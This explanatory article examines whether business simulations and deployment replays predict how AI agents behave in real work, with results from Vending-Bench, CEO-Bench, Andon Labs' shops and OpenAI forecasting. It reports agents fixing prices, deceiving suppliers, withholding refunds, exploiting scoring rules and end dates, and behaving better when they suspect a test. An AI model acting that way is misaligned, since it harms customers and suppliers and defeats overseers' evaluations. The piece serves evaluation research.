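In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro committed 34 violations and was fined $80,000, equal to its starting capital. It recognised in its reasoning that it had to fix the missing certificate, but never applied for one. The fines rightly penalise this, but a real authority would probably have stopped the shop from trading long before the 34th violation.

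Long-term relationships also have little effect on the outcome of a short run. Pan and colleagues found that a script that ignored its relationships with suppliers finished with $105,382 on average, while one that used them carefully finished with $104,904. Loyalty has little time to bring benefits in 30 days. A hospital that has paid on time for ten years might be first in line for gloves during a pandemic, but such a run would show none of that benefit.

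Many of these gaps favour agents that take risks or think only of the short term, because the simulation leaves out consequences that would have punished carelessness or rewarded patience. A tester can sometimes make up for this by reporting known problems, such as price-fixing or weak security, separately from profit.

Changes in the institutions themselves are harder to allow for. Business Arena can introduce a new tariff or compliance rule mid-run, but only because its designers planned for one. It couldn't have the government take over buying a product, as some governments did with protective equipment in 2020.

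A simulator's designers can't deliberately include events they haven't thought of. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that an engineer who understands a possible rocket fault well enough to simulate it can probably avoid it in the prototype. Faults that engineers don't foresee are likely to be missing from the simulator too. Random factory fires in a purchasing simulator may surprise the agent, but the designers had to think of them first.

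### How much realism does a test of judgement need?

Understanding AI argues that a realistic simulation often requires the real-world data it is supposed to replace. By 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, but it had also driven 20 million miles on real roads, so it could check the simulator against real driving. The article is about training AI rather than testing it, and its account of what Waymo's cars can't do is out of date. But its argument also applies to tests, especially tests of running a company or negotiating a contract, where much depends on predicting other people.

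A hospital's simulator needs data about suppliers and patients, which the hospital's human buyers may already have collected over decades. Simulation could then replace years of observing the AI, though it would still depend on that long record of real-world data. The hospital would also need new data for anything its human buyers never tried.

The opposing argument is that a test of judgement needs plausible and varied consequences, not an exact forecast. An agent can look for evidence or give up a failing plan in an invented market as well as in a real one. Some agents in SMB Bench noticed they were losing customers and did little about it, and they were at fault even if real restaurants behave differently from the simulated ones.

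This defence works only if the agent can discover the rules of the invented world. If simulated suppliers don't mind late payment but the agent can't find that out, paying on time is still good judgement, and a lower score for it would be unfair. Varying the rules between runs also helps, because an agent that happens to suit one set of rules will do badly under another.

Which argument is right therefore depends on what the tester wants to know.

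| Question about the agent | Realism the simulator needs |
|---|---|
| Does it look for evidence and change a failing plan? | Plausible consequences that the agent can discover and that vary between runs |
| Does it choose the better of two options, such as one supplier or two? | Enough accuracy to show which option is really better |
| How much money will it save, or how often will it fail? | Probabilities and amounts close to the real ones |
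| Can it handle a situation without precedent? | Several plausible versions of the situation, because no data exist |

For a choice between two options, as with the clinic's move, the simulator only has to put the true figure on the correct side of a break-even point. Suppose a second supplier is worth its cost if the first has more than a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. If the hospital's records are consistent with anything from 2 to 10 per cent, more simulated years won't settle the question, and the hospital needs more data about suppliers.

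For a pandemic or a new kind of trade war, those data may not exist. Testers can then write several versions of the event that differ in how long it lasts and which suppliers fail. They have no grounds for calling an agent's bet on one version correct, but they can check whether the agent prepared for more than one, for example by paying a little extra for a contract the hospital can cancel.

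## What happens when an AI recognises or exploits the simulation?

An agent that pays extra for a contract it can cancel may be preparing for the unexpected, or it may have guessed that a tester is looking for prudence. The tester can't tell which from the order alone. Four separate problems can make an agent's conduct in a simulation a poor guide to its judgement, and they distort the result in different directions.

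| Problem | What the hospital's purchasing agent might do | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises a test | Checks a supplier's accounts because an examiner may be watching | Too favourable |
| It treats the task as a game without victims | Lies to a supplier because no supplier exists | Too harsh about its honesty |
| It exploits the simulator's rules | Pays every bill late because the simulator charges no interest | Too favourable |
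| It has trained in the same or a similar simulation | Avoids supplier 7 because it remembers the fire | Too favourable |

These errors can also hide each other. If an agent is unusually careful in half of its runs and reckless in the rest because it thinks they are a game, its average behaviour may look ordinary, and nobody will notice that the simulation changed it.

### Spoken and unspoken suspicion

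The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. That model is now old, but the result showed that awareness can change a great deal during training, so a figure for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

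Andon Labs presented newer measurements at a conference, in a chart reproduced by the organiser, AI Engineer (2026). It plots voiced awareness against misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against what the developer intended) for four Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Both scores use a scale from 1 to 10, and the awareness axis stops at 2.2. Even a low average can hide frequent suspicion. If a judge gave 10 to every conversation in which the model clearly voiced suspicion and 1 to all the others, an average of 2.2 would mean that the model voiced suspicion in about 13 per cent of conversations.

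A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and a summary of that reasoning may leave out a suspicion the model did mention. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this, because the question itself suggests a test. Developers could train a model to stop mentioning its suspicions, but it might still notice the same clues.

The chart labels one model "unsteered", which appears to refer to a method that doesn't rely on the model's words. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that is stronger in tests than in ordinary conversations. They then weaken the pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, awareness of being tested was probably improving its behaviour. This isn't conclusive, because the pattern may also carry other information, such as how formal the text is.

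A test can understate an agent's failure rate even when the tester discards every run in which the agent voices suspicion, because the agent may suspect a test without saying so. Suppose the purchasing agent suspects a test in 80 per cent of runs, and makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the others. The overall failure rate is then 2.8 per cent. If the agent mentions only a quarter of its suspicions, the tester can discard 20 of every 100 runs. The agent was still suspicious in 60 of the remaining 80, so the failure rate across those 80 is (60 × 1% + 20 × 10%)/80, or 3.25 per cent. In real use, where the agent suspects nothing, it would fail 10 per cent of the time.

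Long runs make suspicion more likely because they contain more clues. Suppliers may all write in the same style, or an office may send the same reply to every message for a year. If an agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing such a clue each simulated day, the chance that it notices one within *n* days is 1 − 0.995^*n*. That is 14 per cent over 30 days and 84 per cent over 365. An agent that keeps notes can also write down its suspicion and reread it every morning.

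A long run at least lets the tester compare the agent's behaviour before and after it voices suspicion. If the agent pays refunds until day 140, writes that the customers seem artificial, and then stops paying, that is some evidence that the suspicion changed its behaviour. But something else may have changed around the same time, such as the amount of cash in the bank. Counterfactual replay, in which the tester restarts the run from that morning with the note removed, can help separate these explanations.

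### Eleven broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

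The agents could complain to the machines' management, which never acted on their complaints. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) relays that every complaint received the same automatic reply, saying that management "may or may not" act on it.

The agents soon made price agreements and broke them. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol began by persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercut them. Across all runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price floors and suggested that the rivals divide the products among themselves.

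The number of broken truces is hard to interpret. The truces are agreements to fix prices, which competition law forbids, and customers usually benefit when somebody breaks one. Breaking a truce is still dishonest towards the rival, but the count also depends on how many truces an agent makes. If Claude Opus 5 had made 30 truces and GPT-5.6 Sol had made three, Claude Opus 5 would have been the more reliable partner.

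Claude Opus 5's treatment of customers is clearer evidence of poor conduct. Across six runs it paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference is about $108 a run, or roughly 1.5 per cent of Claude Opus 5's final balance of about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, with about $7,400, and Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200. Claude Opus 5 therefore gained very little money by ignoring its customers' complaints, and a real shop that did the same could easily lose more than that in sales.

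Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 on the leaderboard for agents that run a machine alone. TechRepublic and Retail Systems mistakenly report that figure as a record from this contest, and Retail Systems names Claude Opus 5 as the winner.

### What the agents wrote about being in a simulation

Retail Systems says that the models in the July test knew they were in a simulation, but quotes no reasoning to support this. The reasoning TechRepublic describes is about penalties. In one run, Claude Opus 5 decided that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear punishment for it.

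*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In another run, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 rationalised misconduct more than any other model it had tested, often by pointing out that nobody real would suffer.

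Believing it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Andon Labs' May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Opus 4.8 wondering what punishment the simulation might contain. It declined to collude because that was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. Both refusals have the same effect on a score that counts cartels, but an agent that behaves well only because it imagines a hidden penalty may stop once it decides there isn't one.

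An AI that mistakes the real world for a simulation can also be dangerous. During misconfigured tests in 2026, some models took actions in the real world.

### Would the agent cheat a real supplier?

One reading of the Arena test is that the agents treated the profit contest as a game like poker, where bluffing isn't considered lying. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts. An earlier Arena prompt went further and threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the document Anthropic published about tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Given such prompts, an agent could reasonably think that giving up sales to keep a truce would mean it had misunderstood the assignment. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Andon Labs itself was not particularly concerned about similar conduct by Claude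 Opus 4.6, because it took place in a simulation.

The opposite reading is that the habits will carry over. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that models may not separate games from reality as people do. A poker player leaves the table and goes home, but an agent receives emails and account balances as text in both a simulation and a real business. Claude World adds that Andon Labs worries that rewarding models for reaching goals during training could produce the same habits everywhere. Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests because nobody would punish it, and that reason would apply equally in a real business with weak supervision.

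Results from later models give some support to both readings. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Three companies trained these models, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models. But all three models worked under the same scoring rule, which may have caused the deception.

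Claude Fable 5's refusals are also ambiguous. It lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that it avoided what others could easily detect rather than what would do the most harm. Its training may instead have discouraged insurance fraud more strongly. To find out, a tester would need to give the agent opportunities for both serious misconduct that is hard to detect and minor misconduct that is easy to detect, and see which it refuses.

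Another experiment could test whether an agent's conduct is a lasting habit or just its way of playing the game. The tester could run the same seeds under two prompts, one that mentions only profit and one that also tells the agent to keep its promises and pay valid refunds. An agent that was only playing the game should change its conduct under the second prompt. TechRepublic cites a related test in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model. Obeying such an instruction would make the agent safer to employ, but it wouldn't show good judgement in situations the hospital has no rule for.

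The reason an agent gives also affects how much a lapse should count against it. "The customers aren't real" no longer applies outside the simulation, provided the agent can tell where it is, but "Nobody will punish me" still can. On that basis, Claude Opus 5's unpaid refunds are more worrying than Claude Fable 5's skipped payment, although an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its decision.

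Small samples also make comparisons between models uncertain. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

### Good results from bad rules

An agent exploits a simulator when it gains from something that would not work outside it, such as lying to a supplier that believes any promise. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It got a 40 per cent discount, although it had bought from competitors and went on to place only one more order with that supplier. In its review of the year, it also listed refusing refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

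Some real suppliers would have believed the same lie, but they could have withdrawn the discount when the orders didn't arrive, and dissatisfied customers could have complained to their banks. Because the simulator leaves out these reactions, it overstates the value of lying and makes an honest agent look like a worse negotiator than it would be in a market where reputations spread.

An agent can exploit a flaw in the simulation without intending to. If it pays one bill late by accident and nothing happens, it may reasonably conclude that these suppliers don't mind, just as a newcomer to a real trade learns its customs. To tell whether the agent is learning or depending on the flaw, the tester can correct the rule and run the agent again from the beginning. An agent with good judgement should discover that late payment now has consequences and adjust. If it keeps paying late, it was depending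 on the flaw.

### Customers who disappear before the last day

The end of a run gives an agent an especially simple way to exploit the rules. Chen and colleagues count only the final cash in CEO-Bench, so the company's customers are worth nothing on day 501, when the run is over. Of the three best finishers, only Claude Fable 5 kept a customer base into the final week. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early in its best run but lost all of it midway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol gradually reduced its customers to zero by day 420.

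A known end date rewards such behaviour because spending comes before income. Suppose it costs $300 in advertising to win a customer who brings in $30 of profit a month. The advertising pays for itself after ten months, so an agent that knows the end date should stop advertising ten months before then. Later, it should also stop looking after existing customers. With CEO-Bench's 30-day billing, a customer who pays on day 480 would next pay on day 510, after the simulation has ended. Keeping that customer happy for the last 20 days costs money and adds almost nothing to the score.

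This reasoning can't fully explain what the two models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had 80 days remaining when its last customer left, enough time to bill each customer at least twice more, and Claude Opus 4.8 had far longer. Both may have abandoned profitable business, or let a declining business go because reviving it looked too expensive. The final balance doesn't show whether a model closed its business on purpose or failed to keep its customers.

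Claude Fable 5 also planned for the end of the simulation. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its cash, in which weekly spending on operations, including customer support, fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. This makes sense under the scoring rule, but a hospital that neglected its suppliers at the end of every year would soon have trouble buying what it needs.

### Making the future count

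At the end of a run, testers can deduct outstanding refunds, unpaid invoices and the cost of undelivered services that customers have already paid for. In the Arena test, this would have removed most of what Claude Opus 5 saved by ignoring refund requests. SMB Bench also deducts money for restaurant accounts whose orders have shrunk. But the simulator can only deduct for what it records, which may not include a supplier's loss of trust.

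A random end date removes the last day on which the agent can safely stop caring. Let *h* be the chance that the run ends after any given month. If a decision today costs the business *L* in every later month, the expected loss that the score will include is

*L*[(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + …] = *L*(1 − *h*)/*h*

Suppose the agent can cut customer support, which saves $20,000 this month but loses $15,000 in every later month. If the agent knows that the run ends this month, the cut looks like a gain of $20,000. If the run instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, the expected later loss is $15,000 × 0.9/0.1, or $135,000. That expected loss is the same in every month, so the agent can never expect to gain by cutting support.

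Random end dates make scores depend more on luck. With *h* at 10 per cent, 27 per cent of runs would end within three months, before many consequences could appear. Testers could run every simulation for at least 500 days and randomise the end date only after that. Even then, the end date could affect the score more than the agent's skill does. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through its best completed run in CEO-Bench but finished with $33,000. Using the same few end dates for every agent and averaging the scores would reduce this problem.

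Testers can also reward lasting value by letting a reference policy run the company for another six months and adding the profit to the score. This is better than adding a fixed amount for each customer. When Claude Fable 5 wrote its forecast, the company had 7,061 customers and $349,000 of customer bills due in the coming week. In the forecast's central case, it would gain only about $8,500 that week after costs. A bonus based on revenue would have made the company look far more valuable than it was. It would also reward agents for attracting customers with huge discounts just before the valuation.

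A scripted successor introduces its own bias, because it may waste good relationships it isn't programmed to use. Reporting cash, unpaid obligations and the successor's profit separately lets a hospital see where an agent's advantage came from.

### Remembering the test

An agent can do well without exploiting any flaw if its model has already learned how the simulation works. Chen and colleagues published their equations, their seed and the complete record of every agent's actions. A model trained on this material could know which customer groups to expect before it paid for any market research, and could copy the fixed rule that beat every model. The result would then measure the model's memory, as with leaked news in a replay of past events.

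A developer can also train a model directly in a simulation, or in a close copy of it. This is fine if the model learns to notice lost customers and carries the skill into other businesses. But if it has learned only that cover should be on by day 14, its score will rise without any improvement in judgement. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over by putting their trained model into a business it had never seen.

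A tester can check for this by comparing the agent with a simple rule in both the public simulation and a new one. Suppose the agent's profit falls from $12 million to $4 million, while a rule tuned separately for each simulation falls from $16 million to $14 million. The new market is then only slightly harder for the rule, so the agent's much larger drop suggests that it relied on familiarity with the public simulation. The drop could also mean that the new market requires a skill the agent lacks, so one comparison isn't enough.

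A model may also behave well because it learned about the test in training. Reports of cartels in Vending-Bench had circulated since at least February 2026, seven months before Andon Labs found that three new models didn't collude. The models might have learned that testers look for price-fixing in simulations like this one. There is no direct evidence that they did, and a real improvement in honesty would look the same. But the models still deceived suppliers, which is at least a reason to test for misconduct that nobody has publicised.

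### Tests that are harder to recognise

Hidden seeds are the easiest protection to add. Remembering a fire at supplier 7 doesn't help an agent in a run without that fire. But the rules stay the same across seeds, so an agent that knows suppliers believe empty promises can exploit this in every run. Hidden seeds also don't make a simulation look less like a test.

Unseen worlds change the rules as well as the setting. A tester might replace the hospital with a school-meals service and alter how suppliers react to late payment. This makes memorised strategies and known loopholes less useful, but the designers may repeat their own habits and blind spots in each new world. Rankings also vary so much between simulated businesses that one unseen world is a poor basis for judging an AI.

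A secret simulated world doesn't stay secret for long, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the tester sends. A contract can forbid the company to train on those prompts, but the tester may have no way to check whether it complies. Replacing the world periodically limits the damage but makes old and new scores hard to compare. Running a few older agents in both versions gives the tester a common reference, if those agents are still available.

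Realism checks measure whether a model can recognise the simulation. The tester can show it records from simulated and real purchasing and ask which are tests. The difference between how often it labels each kind a test matters more than the total. A model that labels 60 per cent of the simulated records as tests, but also 58 per cent of the real ones, can hardly tell them apart. If it labels only 5 per cent of the real ones as tests, the tester should ask what gave the simulation away and fix it. However, the model may not report every clue it uses, and removing clues does not correct memorised strategies or faulty rules.

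A convincing simulation also doesn't show why the agent behaved well. An agent that is always careful because it can't rule out a test will be just as careful in real work while that doubt lasts. The doubt may end if the hospital gives it access to something a tester could hardly fake, such as a bank account with years of transactions that outside records confirm.

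## Does conduct in simulation predict conduct in the real world?

Testers can watch agents in both a simulation and a real job to check whether the simulation ranked the better model higher, gave the right failure rates and revealed the kinds of failure that later occurred. Direct evidence is scarce on all three points. The closest comparison comes from a few small businesses that Andon Labs, the maker of Vending-Bench, has let AI agents run.

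### Real shops with AI managers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in 2025, partly to see how the Vending-Bench results would carry over to a physical shop. An agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The setting was still partly simulated, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

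Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, Claudius. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts. After one customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

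Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase with newer models and more machines. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius also got an AI "CEO", which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds and approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. Anthropic thinks the required checks helped a great deal and the CEO probably didn't. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and its staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement doesn't show how much any one change helped.

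Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions. Saporiti writes that the reporters talked the agent into giving snacks away, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the business went bankrupt.

| Business | Model | Period | Money | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in 2025 | Lost money | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler |
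| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Later in 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | People approved purchases, stocked shelves and undid mistakes |
| Wall Street Journal kiosk | Claude, in the set-ups of both phases | Late 2025 | Went bankrupt | Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening | Since April 2026 | $100,000 to start; losing money in September | Two shop workers |
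| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google Gemini | Since April 2026 | About $21,000 to start; no profit by November | Baristas |

The Decoder gives the length of phase one. Most details about Andon Market come from Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), which reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The agent, Luna, hired its own staff, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

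Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, failed to schedule anyone for opening day (SFist, 2026). It predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone had to remind Luna of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

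The café's agent, Mona, arranged permits, electricity and wholesale accounts competently but ordered badly. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others. Andon Labs suspects that old orders had dropped out of the text the model could see. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

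By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000, although Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs. It had been open for at most 24 days, so sales averaged at least $237 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the fees for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Sales have therefore fallen sharply, unless each customer now spends about $25.

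Curiosity about an AI manager probably explains some of the early trade. *On Running a Real Business*, posted under the San Francisco agent's name, reported growing revenue after 13 days but conceded that novelty brings people in only once. Business Today (2026) described that shop as reportedly profitable in April, but a visitor in September found no customers. A short real trial can therefore mislead as badly as a short simulation. Nobody ran either business with a human manager for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the losses came from poor judgement rather than a poor location or an unpromising idea.

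### Failures that the simulations had and hadn't shown

The business simulations had shown some of these failures, usually in a different form.

| Failure in a real business | Had a simulation shown it? |
|---|---|
| Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Yes. Models invented facts in the original Vending-Bench |
| Luna forgot a policy it had written | Yes, or something close to it. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule and broke it on the next turn |
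| Mona ordered far more than the café needed | Not clearly. Agents in SMB Bench more often ordered too little |
| Claudius gave discounts to people who asked nicely | No. Vending-Bench customers don't haggle with the agent |
| Claudius claimed to be a man in a blue blazer who could deliver goods in person | No, though agents in Vending-Bench also lost touch with their situation |
| Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, then announced that an employee was the new CEO | No |
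| Claudius and its AI manager nearly signed a contract that an American law on onion trading forbids | Not this one. Some simulations include permits or competition law |
| Mona bought eggs that the café couldn't cook | No. A vending machine has no kitchen |
| Hardly anyone came to the shop or the café | No. The simulator supplies the vending machine with customers |

Most of the failures in the lower half of the table depended on either a person who wanted something from the agent or a physical fact that everyone on the premises could see. A designer could now add both to a simulator, but only because someone first watched an agent make mistakes like ordering the eggs in the real world.

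In the Vending-Bench simulation, recent models formed cartels, lied to suppliers and ignored refund requests, while Claudius, which served real customers, was too generous with refunds. A hospital that had read only the simulated results would have guarded against the wrong fault. But this is weak evidence that simulations make agents look ruthless, because Claudius ran on older models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude in simulation. Claudius's customers could also argue with it for as long as they liked, and there were no rival machines to fix prices with.

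### Does the simulation pick the better model?

The real shops cannot show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly, because each used different tools in a different place and usually ran one model at a time. No published study seems to have run the same set of models in matched simulated and real businesses.

Other long records from real settings also seem to lack a matching simulation. The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives several models their own computers, a shared chat and goals such as raising money for charity, for which the first four agents raised about $2,000. Because the models work on the same goal in the same weeks, an observer can compare them more fairly than models that manage different shops. But they also help and hinder each other, so each model's results depend partly on the others. Nobody seems to have built a simulation with the same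 goals to see whether it would rank the models in the same order.

Trading should be the easiest field in which to make this comparison, because testers can replay past markets and then wait for new ones. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki and colleagues, 2016) compared how 888 trading programs written by people performed on past data and on data from after each program was finished. A program's Sharpe ratio on the past data explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in its Sharpe ratio on the later data. The more often people had tested a program on past data, the further its later results tended to fall short. The programs were fixed rules rather than language models, and the later results were still calculated without real orders, but the study shows that a good simulated record can be a poor guide to later performance when people have tuned a strategy to it.

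In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Two made a profit. No one seems to have run a matched backtest (a replay on past prices) of the same six models, and the contest was a single run in a single market. In Wang's stock market replays, two runs of the same model differed by about five percentage points.

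Even a perfect backtest of six models would prove little. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With six models this becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/35. If the simulation contained no information, all 720 possible real rankings would be equally likely. One of them matches the simulated ranking exactly. Five differ by one swap between neighbours (Σ*d*² = 2) and six by two separate swaps (Σ*d*² = 4). So only 12 rankings reach a correlation of 1 − 4/35, or 0.89, and another 12 are equally close to the exact reverse. Together they make up 3.3 per cent of the total, which passes the usual 5 per cent test. The next possible value, 0.83, fails it at 5.8 per cent. A simulation could therefore rank six models quite well and still look no better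 than chance.

### Does it predict how often a model fails?

The best evidence on failure rates comes from chat conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and one OpenAI model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers graded a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates.

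Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested, because everything it reads before replying comes from a real conversation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from conventional tests.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The forecasts came from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

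| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (presenting a calculation as a web search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

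The replay predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half when they increased, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied, with some errors of about a factor of ten.

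Across three releases, the rates forecast by simulation had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates without any simulation would have given 0.87. Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison as their main test, and the simulation did not beat the old rates overall (*p* = 0.66).

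The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Forecasts are most useful for these behaviours, but a developer can't know before release which ones they will be. The simulation also seems better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. For disallowed content such as hate speech, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the existing tests.

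OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. But Williams and colleagues write in an appendix that they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April 2026, after the release though before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. They later corrected two errors that they found after looking at the outcomes. The *p*-value for the comparison with the existing tests was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections.

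To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation did cause the largest errors, and without them the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Designers of simulated businesses have hardly begun to measure their own simulator bias.

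A chat reply is also much easier to simulate than a year of purchasing, because the replay covers only one reply and the simulator doesn't have to predict how the user reacts or what happens the next month. Williams and colleagues extended the method to coding agents by having a language model imitate the agents' tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judge picked the imitation as the real session 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. But convincing sessions can still produce the wrong rate of a behaviour. The published check replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and found similar rates, but that is an easier test than forecasting how a new model will behave.

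### Does it reveal new kinds of failure?

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search. Their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new misbehaviour, so that model provided no second test. The underestimate for GPT-5.4 also shows that simulations can reveal a failure and later produce a badly wrong estimate of its frequency.

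OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and also recommends deliberately trying to provoke them.

In at least one case, tests clearly failed to predict a model's conduct on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that the company paused access. OpenAI then built tests from those incidents, and says that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is the most direct support for the idea that better conduct in a test of long tasks carries over to real use, but OpenAI made the model and gives no figures. The finding also applies only to failures that people had already seen in real work.

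### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study needs a real and a simulated version of the same job, such as a set of vending machines and a simulator of them. Andon Labs already has much of what such a study would need. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, it runs Vending-Bench hundreds of times and also has real machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI.

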